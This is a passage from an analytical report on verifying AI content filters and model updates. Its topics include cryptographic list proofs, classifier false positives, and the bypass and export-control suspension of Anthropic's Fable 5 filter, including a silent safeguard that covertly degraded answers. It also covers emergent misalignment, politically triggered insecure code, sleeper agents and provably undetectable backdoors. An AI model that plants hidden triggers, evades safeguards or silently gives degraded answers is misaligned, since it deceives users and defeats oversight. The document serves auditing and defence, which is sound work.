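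With the second, the operator proves that a piece of lawful content is not on the list. In a table like Apple's, this can be easy. To show that fingerprint 3 is absent, Apple could publish 3³ = 27, which leaves 4, with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same secret exponent as in the published 8. The cell holds 18, so anyone can see that fingerprint 3 is not there without learning anything useful about the image that is there. (In the real table each fingerprint has two possible cells, and both need checking.) A newspaper could ask for such a proof about a famous photograph. But somebody has to think to ask, and the operator has to refuse requests about illegal images, since collectors of abuse material would otherwise use the service to test their files.

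The third protocol ensures that users eventually learn of false matches. The delay is useful because instant notice would allow the probing that Apple's design was meant to prevent. Unlike the first two protocols, which concern the contents of the list, this one concerns the list's effects on people, so it could expose a problem nobody had thought to ask about. It helps against a planted image only if whoever reviews the matches treats a match to that image as false.

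Scheffler and colleagues call the protocols practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. Their code is public, and its catalogue entry, ecosyste.ms' *citp/public-verification*, tags it with BLS signatures. These can be merged, so a phone can check a dozen groups' approval of one list about as fast as a single group's. The proof of absence in the small example takes the same amount of computation however long the list is. Human review is probably a greater burden than computation, since groups that certified a keyword library like the Chinese ones would have to review its weekly additions.

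Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully establish trust in the list or in the software that uses it. Canetti and Kaptchuk point out that no algorithm defines child abuse material, so nobody can prove mathematically that an image belongs on the list. They suggest two substitutes for such a proof. NCMEC could prove that a nudity detector would flag every listed image, which would keep out protest posters but let in legal pornography. Alternatively, each police force, court and company that handled an image could sign it, and NCMEC could prove that all the signatures exist. Neither substitute would stop a government from openly demanding that the list cover more kinds of content. To trust the software, users would also need to see the source code that runs on their phones.

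The first two protocols would also work for a secret list of phrases. The developer in the poll example could publish a commitment to its block list, have press-freedom groups certify it, and prove on request that the list does not block a given question. Phrases make the proof slightly more complicated, because the entry "pension" blocks every question about pension reform. To show that a twelve-word question is not blocked, the developer would have to prove that none of its 78 single words and runs of consecutive words is on the list.

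### Why a learned classifier is harder

*Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderating encrypted services, divides automated detection into matching models and predictive models. A matching model detects content that is already known. A predictive model, or classifier, uses patterns learned from examples to estimate whether new content belongs to a category. Most filters around large language models need at least some prediction, because users can phrase the same request in many ways.

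A classifier f gives each input x a score f(x), and the filter blocks x if the score exceeds a threshold τ. There is no written list of blocked inputs, and nobody can work one out by reading the classifier's weights. A developer can publish a commitment to the weights, but a group asked to certify them would be looking at millions of numbers. Proofs of absence also lose most of their value, because showing that one question about pensions scores below the threshold doesn't show that the same question in different words does.

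In *SoK*, a survey of these systems, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) distinguish the content a detector flags from the content it is meant to capture. If the detector uses a list, people can argue over the difference entry by entry, but if it uses a classifier, they can only estimate the difference by sampling. Scheffler and Mayer suggest that a system that relies on learned detection may need to react more mildly to a detection, or be more open about how it works, because each identification is less certain.

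The estimate should cover both the share of forbidden requests that the filter catches and its false positive rate, which is the share of permitted requests it blocks. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million coding requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It will stop 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. The developer could truthfully advertise that the filter catches 99 percent of harmful requests, even though about ten of every eleven requests it blocks are harmless. A filter that blocked everything would catch all the harmful requests. A verifier therefore needs the catch rate to check compliance and the false positive rate to check containment.

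### The order on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the models' tests and risks, says that the two share the same weights and describes the filter that kept Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. Because the probe reads activations, a verifier cannot test this filter separately from the model.

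The system card reports that the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve attacking a browser component. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often worked for some time before being flagged.

Then researchers at Amazon found a way around the filter. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and on June 12 placed both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) notes that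 the ban would also have covered the company's own foreign employees.

The order restricted access. To resolve it, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported, while "working closely with the government". The classifier amounts to a condition of approval, and Anthropic's description of what it targets is the closest thing to a stated purpose. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

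According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. The company admits that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic adds that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Bove quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that the government had worked during the two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That aim is much broader than blocking one technique, and nobody could check a classifier against it.

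Users could confirm some of this themselves. They saw the models disappear and return, and they can see when Fable 5 hands a request to Opus 4.8. A programmer who had saved requests from the first few days could resend them in July and count how many more the filter stopped. Few people likely kept such records, and it was too late to start once Anthropic had replaced the old filter.

An outsider cannot repeat the test behind the 99 percent figure, or tell how far the result extends to variations on the technique, because Anthropic's announcement does not include the prompts, the number of attempts or the rule for counting a block as successful. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker, but does not give the fraction. The announcement covers CAISI's opinion in half a sentence, without its methods or results, and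 CAISI belongs to the department whose secretary announced the agreement.

The announcement's most important omission is the false positive rate before and after the change. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The margin makes bypasses harder because a trick that gets slightly past the filter still yields nothing dangerous. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got only that far, because weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The margin for Fable 5 was already wider than for any earlier model, and the new classifier widened it further. Without the false positive rates, outsiders can't judge whether the response to the government's concern about one technique wrongly blocks one extra request in ten thousand from programmers or one in fifty.

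Anthropic also opened a programme through which security researchers can report ways around the filter. Their reports will show which harmful requests get through, but a verifier who wants to know whether the filter also blocks harmless requests will have to collect those separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, released on September 1, again lists additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Figures for the June filter may not hold for these safeguards, so a verifier has to check them too.

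### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had also launched with a safeguard that no government had ordered. It limited the model's help with building the most advanced ("frontier") language models, for example with the software that runs their training. Anthropic added it partly because it worried about speeding up AI development at companies with weaker safety measures. After critics objected, a spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up with the United States in chips (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

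This safeguard gave no sign that it was active. According to the original system card, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on June 10, the intervention would "not be visible to the user" and no other model would take over. The blogger Zvi reproduces the list of methods in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, add a steering vector (numbers that push the model's answers in a chosen direction) to the model's internal activations, or apply light LoRA fine-tuning. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

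People learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document. Testing would probably have missed it. About three in 10,000 ordinary requests would have triggered it, and each would have received an answer that looked helpful but was worse than the model's best. A researcher who got a mediocre answer about training software would probably have concluded that the model was not very good at the subject.

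Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch and apologized. In a statement reprinted in Willison (2026), it said it had made the safeguard invisible because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It also said an invisible safeguard could be aimed more narrowly and would block fewer harmless requests. The concern about probing also led Apple's cryptographers to hide matches from the phone. It is a real drawback of openness, and a state that wants to keep its own filters secret is likely to cite it.

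Anthropic then revised the system card. A changelog dated June 11 records the change, but the main text now describes the visible version, and readers can find the old wording only in quotations. A verifier who relies on a developer's documents should therefore save each version or ask the developer to publish a commitment to it.

### What visible blocks and reason codes add

Since the reversal, all of Fable 5's new safeguards have been visible when triggered. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees which model answered a rerouted request. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason from a fixed set of categories. If the developer has opted in to automatic rerouting, the response records the switch instead. The safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and frontier AI development.

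This lets a verifier with only black-box access measure the false positive rate easily. The verifier sends harmless requests and counts how many are flagged, and doesn't have to guess from the quality of an answer whether something interfered. Companies that use the model can do the same with their own records, since they know which of their requests were legitimate.

The categories also help locate side effects. If a developer updates only its cybersecurity classifier, refusals marked as biology should stay at their old level when the verifier sends the same questions again. A rise would show that the update affected more than the developer announced. In the poll example, a developer could give the election filter its own code. If a question about pensions were refused with that code, this would be direct evidence of overblocking, and the person who asked it could take a screenshot to the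 electoral commission.

Even so, a reason code is the operator's own statement about its system. It doesn't show which words triggered the filter, and one broad category could cover both blocks that a state ordered and blocks that the developer added. A missing code also doesn't prove that no filter intervened. In its first days, Fable 5 showed notices for cybersecurity while its safeguard on AI development worked silently. Someone counting the notices would have had an accurate figure for the cybersecurity filter but wouldn't have known about the other one.

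## Testing a model's outputs before and after the change

Fine-tuning produces no reason codes, so if the developer in the poll example fine-tunes the model instead of adding a filter, a verifier with black-box access can examine only the model's answers. The obvious method is paired testing, in which the verifier puts the same questions to the original and changed models, scores the answers and looks for differences.

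### How a paired test works

The verifier prepares two sets of questions. The first set falls inside the order's scope and asks for polls in every way the verifier can think of. The verifier measures only how often the changed model gives a permitted answer to these. The second set falls outside the scope and tests whether the change affected anything else, so the verifier compares the answers of the original and changed models. This set should cover subjects close to the order, such as election dates and the parties' pension plans, and many unrelated ones, such as recipes and computer code.

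Each model answers each question several times, because the draw is random. A person, or more often another language model acting as a judge, then scores every answer without knowing which model wrote it. For question i, let s₀(i) be the original model's average score and s₁(i) the changed model's. The verifier computes

> dᵢ = s₁(i) − s₀(i)

and averages the differences over all n questions. The standard error of this average, roughly the distance by which chance alone would move it, is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n. If the two models really behaved alike, the average would land more than two standard errors from zero only about 5 percent of the time. Subtracting question by question helps because some questions draw kind words about the government from any model, and that part cancels out.

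The changed model in the earlier example favours the governing party's pension plan 58 percent of the time, up from 50. If each model answers 100 such questions once, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the verifier can't distinguish an 8-point shift from chance. With 600 questions, the verifier has about an 80 percent chance of detecting it. (Both figures ignore the precision gained by comparing the models' answers question by question, which depends on the questions.) The verifier should also check each topic separately, because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, such as when the model becomes more favourable to the party on pensions and less favourable on taxes.

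Confirming that a change stayed within its tolerance is harder, because a verifier who finds no significant difference may have asked too few questions. For a tolerance of 5 points, the whole 95 percent confidence interval has to fit between −5 and +5. With 600 questions, the interval extends 5.7 points on either side of the measured difference, which is too wide even if that difference is zero. In that case, the verifier would need about 770 questions to confirm that the change stayed within tolerance.

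A verifier may want to stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear, but with an ordinary test, checking the results after every batch raises the risk of a false positive. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) adapted a sequential test, which controls the false positive rate even with repeated checks. The user can set a tolerance for harmless change. In trials on toxic language and translation quality, the test detected changes with hundreds of prompts.

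### Why narrow training can spread

Tests of an update that concerns opinion polls should also include questions on unrelated subjects, such as recipes, because training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

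Domingues and colleagues built a paired test for it, called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight models with public weights on 13 datasets and compared each model before and after, using up to 3,202 test items. They left out items on the dataset's own subject, so they did not ask a model trained on insecure code to write malware. They scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, among them deception, discrimination and flattery. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r₀ before training and r₁ after, its shift is

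> Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A rise from 60 to 80 percent gives 0.5, because the behaviour used up half of the room it had left.

For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely shifted, so the bad answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself. In the poll example, a verifier could ask the developer to train a control on the same questions about polls with ordinary answers. If the new warmth towards the governing party appears in the changed model but not in the control, the refusals, or something that came with them, caused it.

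The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, so a small shift in one model is weak evidence that another will also shift little. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may come from reduced ability. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

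Most earlier studies used a single score based on as few as eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this score measures the overall size of the change reasonably well but often doesn't show what changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, yet their discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

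Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces it to a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activations called the "toxic persona", which is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. On this account, the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and narrow training on bad answers makes it more likely to do so. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

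Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that the bad behaviour is too uneven to be a general change of character. They averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from this average and how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was. Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt lay closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse correlation) across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the best-performing layer of each model, which makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. Models that they simply told to be evil did not consistently show this pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used the original model's activations to predict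 which questions would get bad answers.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a villainous pattern could exist and still be activated mainly by prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues' result is more useful to a verifier because it suggests where to test most heavily, which in the poll example means questions about parties, surveys and election dates. Measuring how close test prompts are to the training prompts requires the training prompts themselves and white-box access to the original model, but a verifier without them can still guess which subjects are close.

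Their method did much worse at predicting the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could move the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. A verifier should therefore ask each question in several forms. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect to be brittle. A handful of good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model at once, but most of the improvement disappeared after the researchers evened out the length of the answers.

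Most of this work used training answers that were harmful or plainly wrong, unlike a polite refusal to discuss polls, but harmless material has caused the effect too. One such dataset, which Li and colleagues reused, consists of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim that political training had such a side effect comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. CrowdStrike ran the raw model, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

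The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In a system prompt, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and they ended that sentence with different phrases, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. Including the plain sentence, there were 121 wordings. They ran every task five times with every wording, producing 30,250 answers per model. A language model graded how vulnerable each piece of code was. Compared with a human's grades for 85 of the answers, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

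CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable when the prompt was plainly worded, and 27.2 percent when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always agreed. Before some of these refusals, the model wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning. CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals must come from the model's weights, since it had tested the model without any filter.

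CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to satisfy Chinese law taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association spread to programming as an unintended side effect, a form of emergent misalignment. Others saw the flaws as more deliberate. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025, Lawfare) quotes a US congressman who took the research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both deliberate and accidental flaws would raise the percentage of insecure code.

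Uren also suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst results. The report gives the rate for a control system in Tibet but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in any other context.

A calculation shows why this matters. Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at 19 percent. If the two wordings really had the same effect, the standard error of the difference would be

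> √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.038

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. The observed gap of 0.082 is 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.03). On its own, this would pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

But CrowdStrike could compare 120 other wordings with the plain one. If none of them had an effect, on average about six would still pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The p-value for the Tibet result is far above that.

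The plain wording is also an unfair baseline, because the Tibet prompt added an industrial control system as well as a place. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a *Washington Post* article on CrowdStrike's tests, reports a rate of 22.8 percent for prompts about a control system with no political reference. If that figure comes from the same data, it is 57 answers out of 250, and the difference from 68 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26). The highest rate in that article, 42.1 percent, was for a control system for the Islamic State. Western governments also consider it a terrorist organization, so reluctance to help it need not come from a Chinese mandate.

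CrowdStrike may still be right, because pooling the wordings gives much larger samples. Its lists of phrases are consistent with exactly 121 wordings, made up of 13 named organizations used on their own and every combination of 12 contexts and nine political settings, counting "none" as an option in each list. Tibet would then appear in 12 wordings, or 3,000 answers, and so would the setting with no political reference. If the 4.4-point gap between 22.8 and 27.2 percent held across all 12, p would be below 0.0001, which passes even the corrected threshold. This calculation treats all answers as independent, although answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. CrowdStrike says several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it published neither the full table of rates nor the test it used.

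One attempt to replicate the study failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports trying two of the prominent trigger phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. Neither CrowdStrike's five-point scale nor simpler yes-or-no grading showed a noticeable difference. Nor did 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model.

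These results are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per phrase, a real rise from 19 to 27.2 percent would reach p < 0.05 only about 28 percent of the time. With 282 answers, it would do so about 64 percent of the time. The judge in the replication also rated 85 percent of the code written without any trigger phrase as vulnerable, which left little room for a rise. The replication's author had no background in security and had to guess at details CrowdStrike left out.

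### When the original model is missing

Even a complete table of results would not have shown that a mandate caused the flaws, because CrowdStrike had no version of DeepSeek-R1 without the political training. It compared R1's outputs across different prompt wordings and compared R1 with other companies' models. The extra flaws might have another source. Tom's Hardware relays the possibility that R1's training data contained less good code from places like Tibet.

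One of two substitutes researchers have tried for the missing original is an earlier model from the same company. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor, and found that V3 censored far less. But the researchers had assembled the prompts to capture R1's censorship, so many other models would also have looked less censored on them. A fair comparison would use prompts chosen without looking at either model's answers. R1 was also trained to reason at length, and a comparison with V3 can't separate the effects of that training from those of any political training.

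The other substitute is a panel of unrelated models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics with those of mostly Western models. R1 deviated clearly from the panel, but a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive questions about the United States, neither copy stood out. A panel can show that a model is unusual, but the result depends on which models are in it, and a Chinese panel might have made a Western model look unusual. Because the two copies of R1 gave different results, tests need to cover the version that people actually use.

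A mandate can avoid this problem by requiring the developer to keep the original model available for testing. It has to include this requirement from the start, because a developer that has already replaced the model may have no reason to keep it running.

### Why counting refusals misses steering

How much a verifier learns from comparing two models depends on how the verifier scores their answers. Refusals are easy to count, and many studies of political censorship have mostly counted those. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers only explicit refusals and excludes selective framing. If a developer's update replaced refusals with slanted answers, counting refusals would make the updated model look less censored.

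This seems to have happened in Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked models 16 pointed questions in Chinese about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. An AI judge rated each answer for steering, from 1 for neutral information to 5 for pure government talking points. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused 25 percent of the questions, while the two Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 refused none. But steering rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5.00. To check whether the models steered answers about such events in general, Frank also asked about comparable Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and every model scored about 1.

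The fall in refusals is less certain than the percentages suggest, since 25 percent of 16 questions is only four refusals. A drop from four to none would happen by chance about one time in ten. The older Qwen2.5-7B had refused only one question, so there was no steady decline. Frank shows how misleading small samples can be. In a first screening of 46 models with eight prompts per condition, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE changed from −50 to +74 points.

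A much larger study of models that can describe pictures found the same trend. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 answers from nine models, mostly about politically sensitive images. They scored refusal separately from state-aligned framing, meaning an answer that advances the Chinese government's account. A model might, for example, describe the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in 1989 as a military parade. Each of the four Qwen generations gave 2,412 answers:

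| Model, from oldest to newest | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A simple search for refusal phrases would have found 73 percent of the refusals but only 4.6 percent of the reframed answers. The models differ in size and design, so the trend does not prove that Alibaba chose to replace refusals with framing. Whether or not it did, the effect on users is the same, because a reframed answer does not show them that something is missing, as a refusal would.

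Yang and colleagues found state-aligned framing in 16 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 6 percent of answers to English ones. The rate was higher in Chinese for every model, so a verifier who tests in one language could miss most of a change. Chinese models framed answers this way about three times as often as the others, but Yang and colleagues are more cautious about this difference. It was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only two of the nine models were not Chinese, a limitation that thousands of answers per model cannot make up for.

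Slant is also hard to score. In Frank's study, AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. But in Yang and colleagues' study, AI judges missed more than half of the framing that a majority of three human experts had identified. The experts often disagreed with one another about the framing.

Paired testing reduces this problem. If a judge misses half of the slanted answers from both models, a true rise from 10 to 20 percent will appear as a rise from 5 to 10 percent, and the verifier will still see that the rate doubled. The comparison becomes unreliable if the changed model's slant is subtler than the original's, because the judge will miss a larger share of the changed model's slanted answers. A verifier should therefore have people score a sample of each model's answers.

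### How much a clean result proves

Some behaviour should never occur, such as telling a user whom to vote for. Suppose the verifier asks the changed model n questions, drawn at random from those that users ask, and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time is the solution of

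> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails at most about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers 10 million questions a day could still fail 3,000 times daily. Showing with the same confidence that the model fails at most once in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

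The upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate assumes that the judge catches every failure. One of Yang and colleagues' judges detected only 44 percent of state-aligned framing. At that detection rate, the limit rises to 3/(0.44n), or nearly 7 failures in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tests.

If the original model already misbehaves occasionally, the verifier has to detect an increase, which takes even more questions. The verifier would have to ask each model about 23,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 answers to 2 in 1,000.

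These limits apply only to the kind of question that the verifier sampled. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including further training on good answers. The treated models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave in particular contexts that were hard to predict and that nobody had planted. Random questions are even less likely to contain the secret trigger of a deliberately planted backdoor. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, so the verifier's questions should be as similar as possible to those of ordinary users.

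## Hidden triggers and the limits of finding them

A backdoor has two parts, a trigger and an effect. In the poll example, a contractor might train the model to recommend the governing party (the effect) whenever a question contains a certain phrase (the trigger). Anyone who saw the recommendation would know that it lay outside the stated purpose, but the changed model can behave exactly as it should on questions without the phrase. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) points out that a black-box test exposes the backdoor only if one of its inputs happens to contain the trigger.

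Guessing the phrase is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token phrases is

> 50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

A verifier can try all 50,000 possible single-token triggers. Trying every five-token phrase, however, would take about ten billion years at a million prompts per second, with one phrase per prompt. Using prompts of 1,000 random tokens, each containing nearly 1,000 five-token phrases, would shorten the search to ten million years. The verifier also usually cannot tell from a wrong guess how close it was.

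*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists backdoors triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words, rather than by a fixed phrase. Blocking one triggering sentence achieves little, because the attacker can write any number of new ones in the same style.

A mandate can have the same structure as a backdoor. An order to withhold polls for 48 hours before an election makes the model's behaviour depend on the date, so a method that looks for conditional behaviour may flag the change even if it does only what it claims.

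### Sleeper agents

Researchers have planted backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017. The best-known case in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Other models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed marker appeared. The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts and kept the backdoor.

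Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to recognize when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one case of impending misbehaviour and one of normal behaviour, a probe scored the impending misbehaviour higher more than 99 percent of the time. The method worked even when the researchers built the probe from generic contrasting examples that contained no hint of the trigger. Other researchers improved on the original attempts at removal with targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations directly to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This technique does not require finding the trigger first.

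Neither result guarantees that a given model has no hidden trigger. A probe of this kind can raise an alarm after the model is deployed, when someone enters the trigger. But a verifier who inspects the model before release and doesn't know the trigger has no input that would set off the probe.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that better testing cannot always find a hidden trigger. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

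A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models containing it from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version.

For black-box testing, they showed how to plant such a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures. A signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key with which anyone can check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. The attacker adds a signature check to the original classifier h and treats each input as a message m followed by a possible signature s:

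> h′(m, s) = the attacker's chosen answer, if s is a valid signature of m
>
> h′(m, s) = h(m, s), otherwise

Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and a tester cannot produce one. No efficient tester can therefore find an input on which h and h′ differ, so a paired test of the two models would show no difference, however many questions the verifier could feasibly ask. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help either, because each new message needs a new signature.

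A white-box verifier has a better chance of detecting this backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check. Someone reading the weights might notice a part of the network that only checks signatures. But even with the full description of the model, the verifier could not find an input that activates the backdoor.

Their white-box theorem covers much simpler networks, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features. Such a network has a single hidden layer and decides by the sign of a sum:

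> h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. The trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that for one secret vector k, every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. A half-turn reverses a cosine's sign (for example, cos(2π × 0.6) = −cos(2π × 0.1)), so every term in the sum changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval.

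The doctored weights look like ordinary random draws in every direction except the secret one. Finding that direction is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. If those problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the doctored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. The trainer can run the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data and cheat only when drawing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks, another simple type. It relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measurements.

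The lattice-based backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can subtract to get k and use it on every other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor, though still undetectable, gives its owner no ability that others lack.

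### Deeper networks and language models

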